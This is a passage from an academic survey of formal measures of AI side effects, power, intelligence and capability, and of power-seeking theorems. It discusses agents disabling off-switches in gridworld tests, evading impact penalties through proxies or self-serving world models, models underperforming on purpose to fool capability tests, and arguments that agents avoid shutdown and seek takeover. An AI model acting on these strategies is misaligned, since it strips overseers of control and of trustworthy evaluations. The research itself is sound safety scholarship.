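The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Using it assumes that the world was already well arranged. The agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, so it has a reason to prevent them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt to prevent it.

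The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. Using it means assuming that processes under way at the start will keep the world in good order. It avoids the problem in the sushi example but creates another. If an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have carried it to destruction, the rescued vase still counts as a departure from the baseline, in which the vase is destroyed. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore has a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

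The formula above uses the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which makes a new comparison between acting and doing nothing at each step. It assumes that the agent's surroundings, including the people in them, keep adjusting to what the agent has already done. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and is never penalized for doing nothing.

However, comparing an action with only one step of doing nothing may not reveal the action's effect. Suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it waits for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now seems to change little. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. The remedy is to compare what would happen if the agent took the action and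 then did nothing for several steps with what would happen if it did nothing throughout.

It can also be hard to say what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes. The baseline therefore includes a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

### Reachability as a special case

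Before attainable utility preservation, researchers had tried penalising an agent for making the baseline state unreachable. This gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since the original state is out of reach either way. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* looks at every state instead:

d(s; b) = (1/N) Σₓ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

where b is the baseline state, N is the number of states, and reach(s, x) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps it takes to get from s to x by the best route. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. Breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach than breaking one.

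Attainable utility yields the same quantity if there is one auxiliary goal per state, each goal gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches its state and 0 otherwise, and only losses count. The choice of goals changes the penalties at the panel. Ignoring delays, an agent that hasn't pressed a button can reach five states: the untouched room and the four results. After any press it can reach only one of them, so all four buttons get the same penalty of 0.8. With light and privacy as the auxiliary goals, on-and-shut had a much smaller penalty than the others.

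A penalty on lost empowerment would be cruder than either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy the sushi and replace it with a vase without losing any empowerment, because the number of states it could reach might stay the same. Relative reachability counts the loss of the particular states that contained the sushi.

### The gridworld tests

The early evidence came from gridworlds, simulations in which an agent moves between the squares of a small board. Turner and colleagues used five, each with a different behavior for the agent to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a vase back on the conveyor belt after rescuing it, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In each trial, they drew 30 auxiliary goals by default, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1.

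| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, with lookahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same without lookahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
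| Losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together, since otherwise an agent would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't cause side effects". But the states of these worlds included little beyond the positions of the agent and a few objects, so almost any random goal depended on the things the tests were about. That wouldn't be true in a world full of irrelevant detail.

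The results also do not show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. The version of relative reachability in the table used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and their rule for which changes to count. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the baseline matters more than the choice between the two measures. In the sushi test, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is taking the dish, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalised using either measure scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either of the other baselines.

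Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The weight of the penalty, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 and report that their agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, whereas Krakovna and colleagues tried a range of weights in each environment and kept the one that worked best.

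### What later work found missing

People can pick the best weight afterwards only if they already know which behaviour is bad. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider the alternative of starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works if some range of weights makes the agent both useful and safe, and if people can tell when they have left that range. However, the agent may foresee a long-term effect that people don't. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the original method requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal and doesn't guarantee how often harm will occur.

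A more basic problem is that the penalty covers only what the agent itself could achieve. Naiff and Goel, citing Stuart Armstrong's work, explain that an agent can avoid a penalty on gaining power by building a second machine that it doesn't control, or by persuading a person to act for it. A penalty on losing abilities is harder to evade this way, but a powerful enough agent could change the world drastically and still keep all its own options open.

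The agent also calculates the penalty from its own model of the world. As that model changes, the agent's idea of a small effect could diverge from people's, and the agent has an incentive to adopt a model in which its plans appear harmless.

### Axioms for a person's power

A different approach is to measure what people can achieve, instead of what the machine can. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want an AI system to protect and increase human power without having to guess what anyone currently wants. They represent a goal as a set of states in which someone would count it as achieved. A person's *capability* for a goal is the discounted probability that they would achieve it if they tried:

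C(s) = 1 if the goal holds in s, and otherwise γ × E[C(next state)]

with C(s) = 0 if the process ends without success. Unlike attainable utility, this doesn't assume perfect play. It relies on a model of how people behave when they pursue a goal, including their mistakes and their expectations about others. Six axioms narrow down the form of C but don't fix it, and Heitzig and Potham say openly that they chose the simplest form that fits.

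Seven further axioms govern how a person's capabilities combine into a single figure for their power:

- *Neutrality.* Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- *Monotonicity.* Power rises smoothly whenever any capability rises.
- *Independence.* If a person is equally capable of some goal in two situations, that goal doesn't affect which situation gives them more power.
- *Unreachable goals.* Adding a goal that the person can't achieve changes nothing.
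- *Reliability.* Shifting some capability from a less achievable goal to a more achievable one increases power.
- *Delay.* Discounting all capabilities equally doesn't change the ranking of situations.
- *Additivity.* If two parts of a person's life don't interact, and each combined goal joins one goal from each part, the power from the two parts adds up.

The first four imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal, where the same function turns each capability into its term. Reliability makes this function curve upwards, and the delay axiom makes it a power, C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1. Additivity then requires a logarithm:

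I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Someone who can achieve any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The four-button panel therefore gives 2 bits if each combination is a goal and we ignore the short delay. With ζ = 2, the noisy lamp gives log₂(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes two cases symmetric. A reliable lamp gives its user 1 bit of power, and a lamp that comes on at random half the time, whatever the user does, gives 1 − ζ bits, which is −1 when ζ is 2. The argument isn't strong, because they also require that every state achieve at least one possible goal, and under that rule a person's power can't be negative.

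This value of ζ also puts rather little weight on reliability. The sixteen buttons that each work half the time would give someone 2 bits of power, twice as much as a perfect on-off switch. The switch would give more only if ζ were above 3. Goal-averaged power is also higher for the buttons (0.71 to 0.67). The low weight on reliability also affects how many options a machine would offer a person. An empowerment-maximising machine would offer as many as it could, while Heitzig and Potham's would stop when further options caused too many mistakes. If a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular alternative, the formula gives the highest power for a menu of about 19 options, from which they would choose correctly only about half the time.

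Yang and colleagues left open how to weigh one person's influence against another's. Heitzig and Potham use further axioms to give the most weight to the people with the least power. At one setting of their formula, reducing one person's power from one bit to zero outweighs any gain in power for three other people who started with one bit each.

Neutrality applies only to goals that are already on the list, so it doesn't guarantee fairness between all possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' robot, for example, can choose between seven irrelevant switches and an interface for four goals. If only those four goals are on the list, the useful interface gives 2 bits of power and the switches give none, as one would hope. If the designer also lists each of the 64 switch patterns that the person could produce in three steps, then, ignoring delays, power matches the earlier empowerment scores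 for final states. The switchboard gives 6 bits and the useful interface gives 2.32, because its untouched switches already satisfy one of the new goals. The formula obeys all seven axioms with either list, and the axioms provide no basis for choosing between the lists.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the result if it divides some goals into many more variations than others or defines some much more broadly. They suggest basing the list on what large language models have learned about human goals in general. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, mention a companion paper on how a machine with this kind of objective could game the choice of its own goals.

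Another suggestion is to treat every state in the machine's model of the world as a possible goal, so that no separate list is needed. The number of goals then depends on how finely the model divides the world. If the model records each light separately, the prisoner with a thousand coloured lights has about 1,000 bits of power.

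## Universal intelligence and optimisation power: competence without chosen tasks

Unlike attainable utility, a measure of competence has to use the policy the agent actually follows. To do this without choosing tasks, Legg and Hutter (2007) propose in *Universal Intelligence* to score that policy in every environment a computer could simulate. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalise each part of it.

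### Performance in every computable environment

An environment here determines, perhaps with some randomness, what the agent observes and how much reward it gets after each action, so each environment comes with its own goal. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The *universal intelligence* of a policy π is

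Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all these environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits.

K is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 more bits than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight.

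There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Simplicity is only one possible rule for setting the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

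IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low by this measure because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter argue that a basic program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats them, would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding K would require checking whether any shorter program gives the same output. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Running the candidates for longer can lower an estimate of K but can't confirm that it is final. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating universal intelligence by testing an agent on randomly generated programs. Legg and Veness (2011) warn in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way is not straightforward.

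### What depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In theory, the language is a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call the one that defines K the *reference machine*. Any universal Turing machine can simulate any other using a fixed translating program, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most the length of the translator.

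This provides limited reassurance because K is an exponent, so a translator of 100 bits allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that when the task is to predict a sequence, the choice of machine matters only while the sequence is short, because the data eventually outweigh it. An agent that acts may not get that much data, since its first mistake can be permanent.

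Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how bad this can get. Their results involve AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent scores higher than AIXI if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter use discounted rewards and a slightly larger set of environments, and their scores lie between 0 and 1. For any positive number ε, however small, they proved that:

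- Whatever machine the measure uses, AIXI built with some other machine scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- Whatever machine AIXI uses, there is a machine for the measure on which AIXI scores at most ε and the best agents score at least 1 − ε.
- For any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores within ε of the highest possible score.

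They also proved that if rewards stop counting after some fixed time, there is a machine on which all policies score the same.

In the first result, the other machine assigns a great deal of weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular bad policy, but yields no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI sticks to the bad policy unless it already expects very little reward from it, and therefore never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards.

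A small version of their construction shows how the choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose an agent must start by going left or right. One agent is an excellent learner that happens to start by going left. The other always goes right. On machine L, the one-bit program 0 produces an environment that gives a total reward of 1 to any agent that starts by going left, and nothing to any other. Every other program on L consists of seven 1s followed by a program in an ordinary language. Machine R is the same, except that its one-bit program rewards starting to the right. On each machine, the one-bit program's environment has a weight of ½, and all the others together have a weight of at most 1/128.

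| Agent | Score on machine L | Score on machine R |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent learner, starts left | at least 0.5 | at most 0.008 |
| Always goes right | at most 0.008 | at least 0.5 |

The machines assign the same complexity to every environment except the two special ones. A similar construction can reverse the ranking of any two agents that would ever act differently after the same experience, by rewarding one of them when their actions differ.

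Removing the weights doesn't help. Without them, one policy would clearly beat another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy beats any other in this way, because for every policy there are environments where it earns high rewards and its rivals earn low ones.

### Would natural machines agree?

Nobody would design a computer like L or R for any other purpose. Legg and Hutter knew the choice of machine could change the ranking, but expected it to make little difference for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. They also thought the ranking of simple agents, such as the basic learner, would be mostly the same across natural machines.

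Leike and Hutter's theorems don't refute this, since they show only that bad machines exist, and Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural. The basic learner would plausibly rank above Deep Blue under any ordinary programming language, because it does better in so many simple environments. Close comparisons are less secure. Two strong agents may perform differently in only a few environments, and their order then depends on which of those have the shortest programs. Evaluators often care about these close comparisons.

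It has also proved hard to say what makes a machine natural. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't rule out L, which needs only seven extra bits to run any program in the ordinary language and can be described in that language in a few lines. Leike and Hutter add that this requirement just moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. They also report that Markus Müller tried to weight each machine by how easily the others simulate it, but failed because no stable set of weights exists. Averaging over all the machines doesn't solve the problem either. For sequence prediction, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that any such average is equivalent to using some single universal machine.

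Symmetry is a more promising requirement. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) considers machines on which swapping an environment's rewards and punishments leaves it equally simple. An agent that ignores rewards must score 0 on such a machine, so an agent that does nothing can no longer score highly. Symmetry also rules out L and R, because an agent that gains by starting left in one environment loses the same amount by starting left in the version with rewards and punishments swapped.

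Two symmetric machines can still rank agents differently. One might have a very short program for an environment that gives a small reward, then a large one if the agent goes left, and the other might have the same for going right. The first machine would give a higher score to an agent that goes left after a reward and right after a punishment, and the second to an agent that does the opposite. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also proposes symmetry, but concedes that properties that make a machine desirable in itself are hard to find.

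The 2021 paper suggests that dependence on the machine could even be useful. An evaluator measuring chess intelligence could pick a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. That is a fair use of the formula, but the evaluator would still be choosing tasks, indirectly, through the choice of machine.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) deliberately picks a machine that reflects human culture, a language model. The programs are prompts, and a prompt's length in bits depends on how improbable it is under the model. A question's difficulty is the lowest total, among prompts that produce the answer, of the prompt's length plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (chunks of text) the model processes. For example, the test-taker might have to continue the list "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A bare Turing machine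 would need a long program, but a language model needs only a phrase about Mediterranean countries in clockwise order.

Hernández-Orallo gave such questions to twelve language models. They did worse on questions the method rated as more difficult, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and their overall ability correlated at 0.76 with an existing index of AI capabilities. These results are encouraging, but the reference model and the tested models all learned from human writing, so the results don't show that the ranking would stay the same after a switch to a very different machine. Continuing sequences is also much narrower than acting in every computable environment.

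A scale of difficulty also helps when there are infinitely many tasks. Burden and Hernández-Orallo plot an agent's success rate against difficulty and define capability as the area under the curve. One learning agent in their paper has an average score of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. Adding more and more tasks that are too hard for it would drive its average towards 0 but leave its capability unchanged. Someone still has to choose the mix of tasks at each level of difficulty.

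### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that needs no reference machine. In Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the idea is to see how small a target the agent hit. One counts the possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the outcome it achieved, and takes their share of all possible outcomes:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

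An agent at the four-button panel wants on-and-open and is indifferent among the other three outcomes. If it gets on-and-open, it has hit one outcome in four, which is 2 bits. If it gets anything else, all four outcomes are at least as good as the one it got, so it scores 0. An agent with the same preferences that presses at random therefore averages half a bit.

Suppose a more detailed description splits each of the other three outcomes into five. On-and-open is then one outcome in sixteen, so the same press scores 4 bits. If the description instead splits only on-and-open into five, all equally good, then five of the eight outcomes count as successes and the press scores about 0.68 bits. Splitting all four outcomes into five brings the score back to 2 bits.

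Yudkowsky allows weighting the outcomes instead of counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. Splitting an outcome then doesn't change the score, because its versions share its probability, but the score now depends on the default. If the default is a random press, getting on-and-open scores 2 bits again. If the default is to leave the panel alone, the room is certain to stay dark and shut, so the same press scores infinitely many bits. A commenter on that post pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that working out the right default is the whole problem.

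The measure also requires specifying the agent's preferences. An evaluator who could choose any preferences could claim that the agent wanted whatever happened and give it the highest possible score. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the preferences from some of the evidence and using them to predict the rest. Describing something as an optimiser is worthwhile only if the improvement in prediction outweighs the added complexity of the description.

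A high score doesn't always mean much competence, even when the preferences and outcomes are settled. In one example from commenters on Yudkowsky's post, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account gains more optimisation power than Einstein, because the measure mixes competence with position. In another, printing ten million identical bits hits one of only two acceptable outcomes out of 2^10,000,000 and scores 9,999,999 bits, while printing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song scores less and is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that printing identical bits would be the harder task for someone who could only try random strings, and that it seems easy because people immediately see a short program that does it. He thinks a measure of how impressive a solution is should build on optimisation power instead of replacing it.

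Another example, more important for safety, is an AI that wants to stop a particular coin from landing heads. It can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then surrounds the sun with machinery to make sure the coin is gone. The measure leaves out the AI's effects on everything except the coin.

### What it takes for a model to have a capability

Philosophers have long analysed ability in terms of trying. On this analysis, people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to machine-learning models. On their account, a model has a capability if there are conditions, such as a suitable prompt, under which it reliably succeeds at the task whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience, without claiming that models have intentions.

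An evaluator can test whether an output is an attempt at the task by changing the question. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the wording becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything fails the first check, so its correct answer isn't evidence that it can add. The evaluator discards the outputs that aren't attempts and repeats the procedure under different conditions, looking for any under which the remaining outputs are reliably correct.

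This account helps separate ability from willingness. If training makes a model refuse to write hate speech but an unusual prompt still gets it to comply, the model has kept the capability and tries less often. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the account is less clear about a model that would never try under any prompt. The behavioural test can also give the wrong result for a model that fails on purpose. If a model always gives the correct sum plus one, its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it appears to be trying to add and failing. Harding and Sharadin accept that the test is sometimes inadequate and that evaluators may need to examine a model's internal workings.

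Their account does not need a benchmark. This is useful because many capabilities have none, and a fixed set of questions may not match how people will use the model. But the evaluator still has to choose a task by naming the capability, producing questions that call for it, and deciding what counts as success. The result depends on that choice. For example, the model that always answers one too high gets every addition question wrong, but gets every question right if the task is to add two numbers and then add one.

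## Power-seeking arguments and the way outcomes are counted

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a capable agent to seek power whatever it ultimately wants. The usual reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent could be very intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. For most goals, the agent would be more likely to succeed if it had more power, such as money, computers, or freedom from being switched off.
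3. An agent that chooses well will therefore probably pursue power.
4. It will pursue enough power to take control away from people permanently.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this reasoning and coined the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that most goals have such means in common. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) states the core of the reasoning, that "power is useful for pursuing objectives".

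The phrase "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the possible goals and the weight of each. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, so if goals are reward functions, the possible goals depend on which outcomes count as distinct in the description.

The later steps also have gaps. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and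 Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom also needs to explain what it means for an action to promote a goal.

### How the theorem counts goals

Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* makes the claim about most goals precise. It describes what an agent can do in terms of *visit distributions*, which list how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in one state forever counts as 10 visits to it. If the agent alternates between two states, the count is 5.3 for the state it starts in and 4.7 for the other. Multiplying each state's count by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's total reward.

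Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and can never leave. Each room has a front, where the agent arrives, and a back. In the left room, the agent can stay at the front or keep moving between front and back. In the right room, it can also stay at the back. The right room *contains a copy* of the left room, because every visit distribution available on the left is also available on the right if we relabel the left room's front and back as the right room's.

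If any reward function makes the left room better, swapping the rewards of the two fronts, and those of the two backs, makes the right room better. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right. Some reward functions favour the right both before and after the swap, because the right room has an extra option.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting such rearrangements. They take a reward function and consider every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. Whatever the original reward function and discount factor, at least as many shuffled versions favour the right room as favour the left. They compare this to giving each version one vote, but acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

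Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run, so only where they end up matters. If an agent can end up in any of at least three states and stay there, most shuffled reward functions favour avoiding any particular one of them. Shutdown is usually a single state in such models, so most favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who is caught by a ghost right away ends at one particular game-over screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other final situations.

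The move that gives an agent more power isn't always the best one. Suppose a traveller will settle in one of three towns and can go first to either a crossroads or a fork. The crossroads leads to the first town and to the fork, and the fork leads to the other two towns. If only the towns carry rewards and the traveller is very patient, goal-averaged power is 3/4 at the crossroads and 2/3 at the fork. But the traveller should go straight to the fork two times in three, because the crossroads is a detour unless the first town is best. Turner and colleagues prove this with an example that has the same figures.

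They say their theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, but they conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

### One shutdown state or nine

Suppose an agent can shut down or do one of three jobs, and each of the four end states gets an independent random reward from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best a quarter of the time.

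Now suppose the agent can leave one of nine messages on its screen as it shuts down, and someone describes these as nine different states, although neither the agent nor its off-switch has changed. If all twelve states get independent rewards, one of the nine shutdown states is best three quarters of the time.

The conclusion of Turner and colleagues' theorem reverses in the same way, because the nine shutdown states contain a copy of the three jobs. Most shuffled reward functions still favour avoiding any particular end state, since each is best only one time in twelve. But this no longer implies that the agent will avoid all nine shutdown states.

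The effect of splitting shutdown depends on whether the agent can choose among the versions. If chance picks the message, the agent values shutdown at the average of nine rewards, which is rarely high enough to beat the best of three jobs. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the figures are:

| Description of shutdown | How often shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| One state | 25% |
| Nine states, the agent chooses, independent rewards | 75% |
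| Nine states, chance chooses, independent rewards | 14% |
| Nine states, all with the same reward | 25% |

A defender of the theorem can reasonably object to counting an agent's shutdown as nine options, because a real agent has little control over anything once it is off. That objection doesn't apply when the agent has real choices that are all harmless.

### Dreamland

Thorstad develops this objection by replacing the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in a single step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most shuffled reward functions favour entering it.

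Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers can remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this reply, but defenders who make it give up the counting argument. If a thousand ways of counting sheep amount to roughly one outcome, they need some reason other than the number of states to think that the outcomes of staying on are more varied.

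One reason may be that people usually want agents to affect the world outside them, and a running agent can do that in many more ways than one counting sheep in Dreamland. So the goals people give agents may distinguish many outcomes outside Dreamland and few inside it. But this is a claim about which goals agents will have, and it needs its own evidence.

Thorstad also objects that shuffled goals are little help in predicting what an agent with a particular goal will do. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would lead it to stay on. One could reply that such an agent is lucky to have that goal. Thorstad answers by imagining someone who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three quarters of the rearrangements of this person's values would favour a crime. Adding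 more crimes to the list would raise that share, but it wouldn't make the person much more likely to have criminal values, because people don't get their values by shuffling.

Even an agent that avoids shutdown may not want to control people. An agent that wants to save whales seeks power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, whenever it puts itself in a better position to save whales.

### Four ways to have more power

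A more general argument might avoid some of these problems. Tarsney (2025) looks for one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly in response to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility and make a finite series of choices that ends in one of at least three outcomes. He describes the power of a position by its reachable set, which is the set of outcomes the agent can still reach from it.

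He assumes very little about how likely different goals are. The distribution of goals must be *symmetric*, meaning that swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely goal. It must not rule out any range of utility functions, and there must be no chance that an agent values every outcome equally. A result has to hold for every distribution that meets these conditions. The description of outcomes still matters, because a distribution that is symmetric over four outcomes usually won't be symmetric if one splits one of them into nine.

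Tarsney defines four ways in which position A can give an agent more power than position B, and asks how an agent with a random goal would choose between them:

| Relation | A has more power than B if | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A's reachable set contains all of B's and something extra | More likely to be A, but not certain |
| Interiority | B's reachable set lies inside A's without touching its edge | A, with probability 1 |
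| Permuted inclusion | A's reachable set contains a relabelled copy of B's and something extra | At least as likely to be A, but perhaps no more likely |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of B's reachable set lies inside A's without touching its edge | More likely to be A, but not certain |

Interiority guarantees the choice because the agent can always improve on its best option at B by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This is why anyone who wants the light either on or off would prefer a reliable lamp to the noisy one.

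Permuted inclusion can hold without making an agent more likely to choose the option that gives more power. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery available by going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and an agent with the opposite preference will go down. These preferences are equally likely, and the extra lottery benefits only agents that would go down without it.

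The relations that don't involve relabelling support some familiar claims. An agent that gets free information can always ignore it, so it loses no options. Tarsney argues that an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same results as if it had died. But he acknowledges that real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others, so these relations will rarely apply exactly.

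### Why no complete ranking works

All four relations leave some pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can correctly predict, for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions, which of two positions an agent is more likely to choose.

His proof works with any number of outcomes from three up. With four, an agent chooses between two positions, which we can call Veto and Boost. In Veto, it rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3. In Boost, it picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6. The best expected utilities are:

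| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A random agent will probably choose Veto if nearly all agents are easy to please, and Boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations can meet the conditions, so any ranking of the two positions, including a tie, is wrong for at least one population.

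Numerical measures have this problem too. Veto has an empowerment of about 0.42 bits and Boost has 0.21, so an evaluator who used empowerment to predict choices would be wrong about agents that are hard to please. With independent uniform rewards, goal-averaged power is 0.6 in both positions. Tarsney also considers the highest probability an agent could give to each possible set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. This measure is also equal in both positions, at about 0.65.

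### Near-absolute power

An agent with *absolute power* can bring about any outcome with certainty. Its reachable set contains every probability distribution, so no other position can be better for any goal. This includes Veto and Boost, which are hard to compare with each other because they help with different kinds of goals.

This can make large risks worthwhile. An agent that is hard to please and expects 1/2 from Boost would accept a risk of up to 1/2 of an outcome it values at 0 in exchange for a chance of absolute power. An agent that is easy to please would accept a risk of up to 1/6. If the alternative were Veto, the agent that is easy to please would accept no risk, because it could use Veto to guarantee a good outcome.

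Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the reachable set. Suppose an agent can give any one outcome a probability of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the other three. This is worth 0.99 to the agent that is easy to please and 0.97 to the one that is hard to please. Both prefer it to Boost, and only the agent that is easy to please prefers Veto, by 0.01.

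Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting how agents will behave when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than when they are among many powerful rivals. Under his definition of power, one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

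### When the choice is part of the outcome

Gallow asks whether the description of an outcome should include the agent's choice. Different acts can lead to the same outcome in a *small-world* decision, but not in a *grand-world* decision, where the outcome includes what the agent did. Gallow thinks a grand-world description is right for arguments about catastrophe. An agent calculating the digits of π might prefer not to take time off to seize the world's resources, and a small-world description could rule out that preference from the start. With a grand-world description, the reachable set after one choice never contains the reachable set after another, so inclusion and interiority don't apply.

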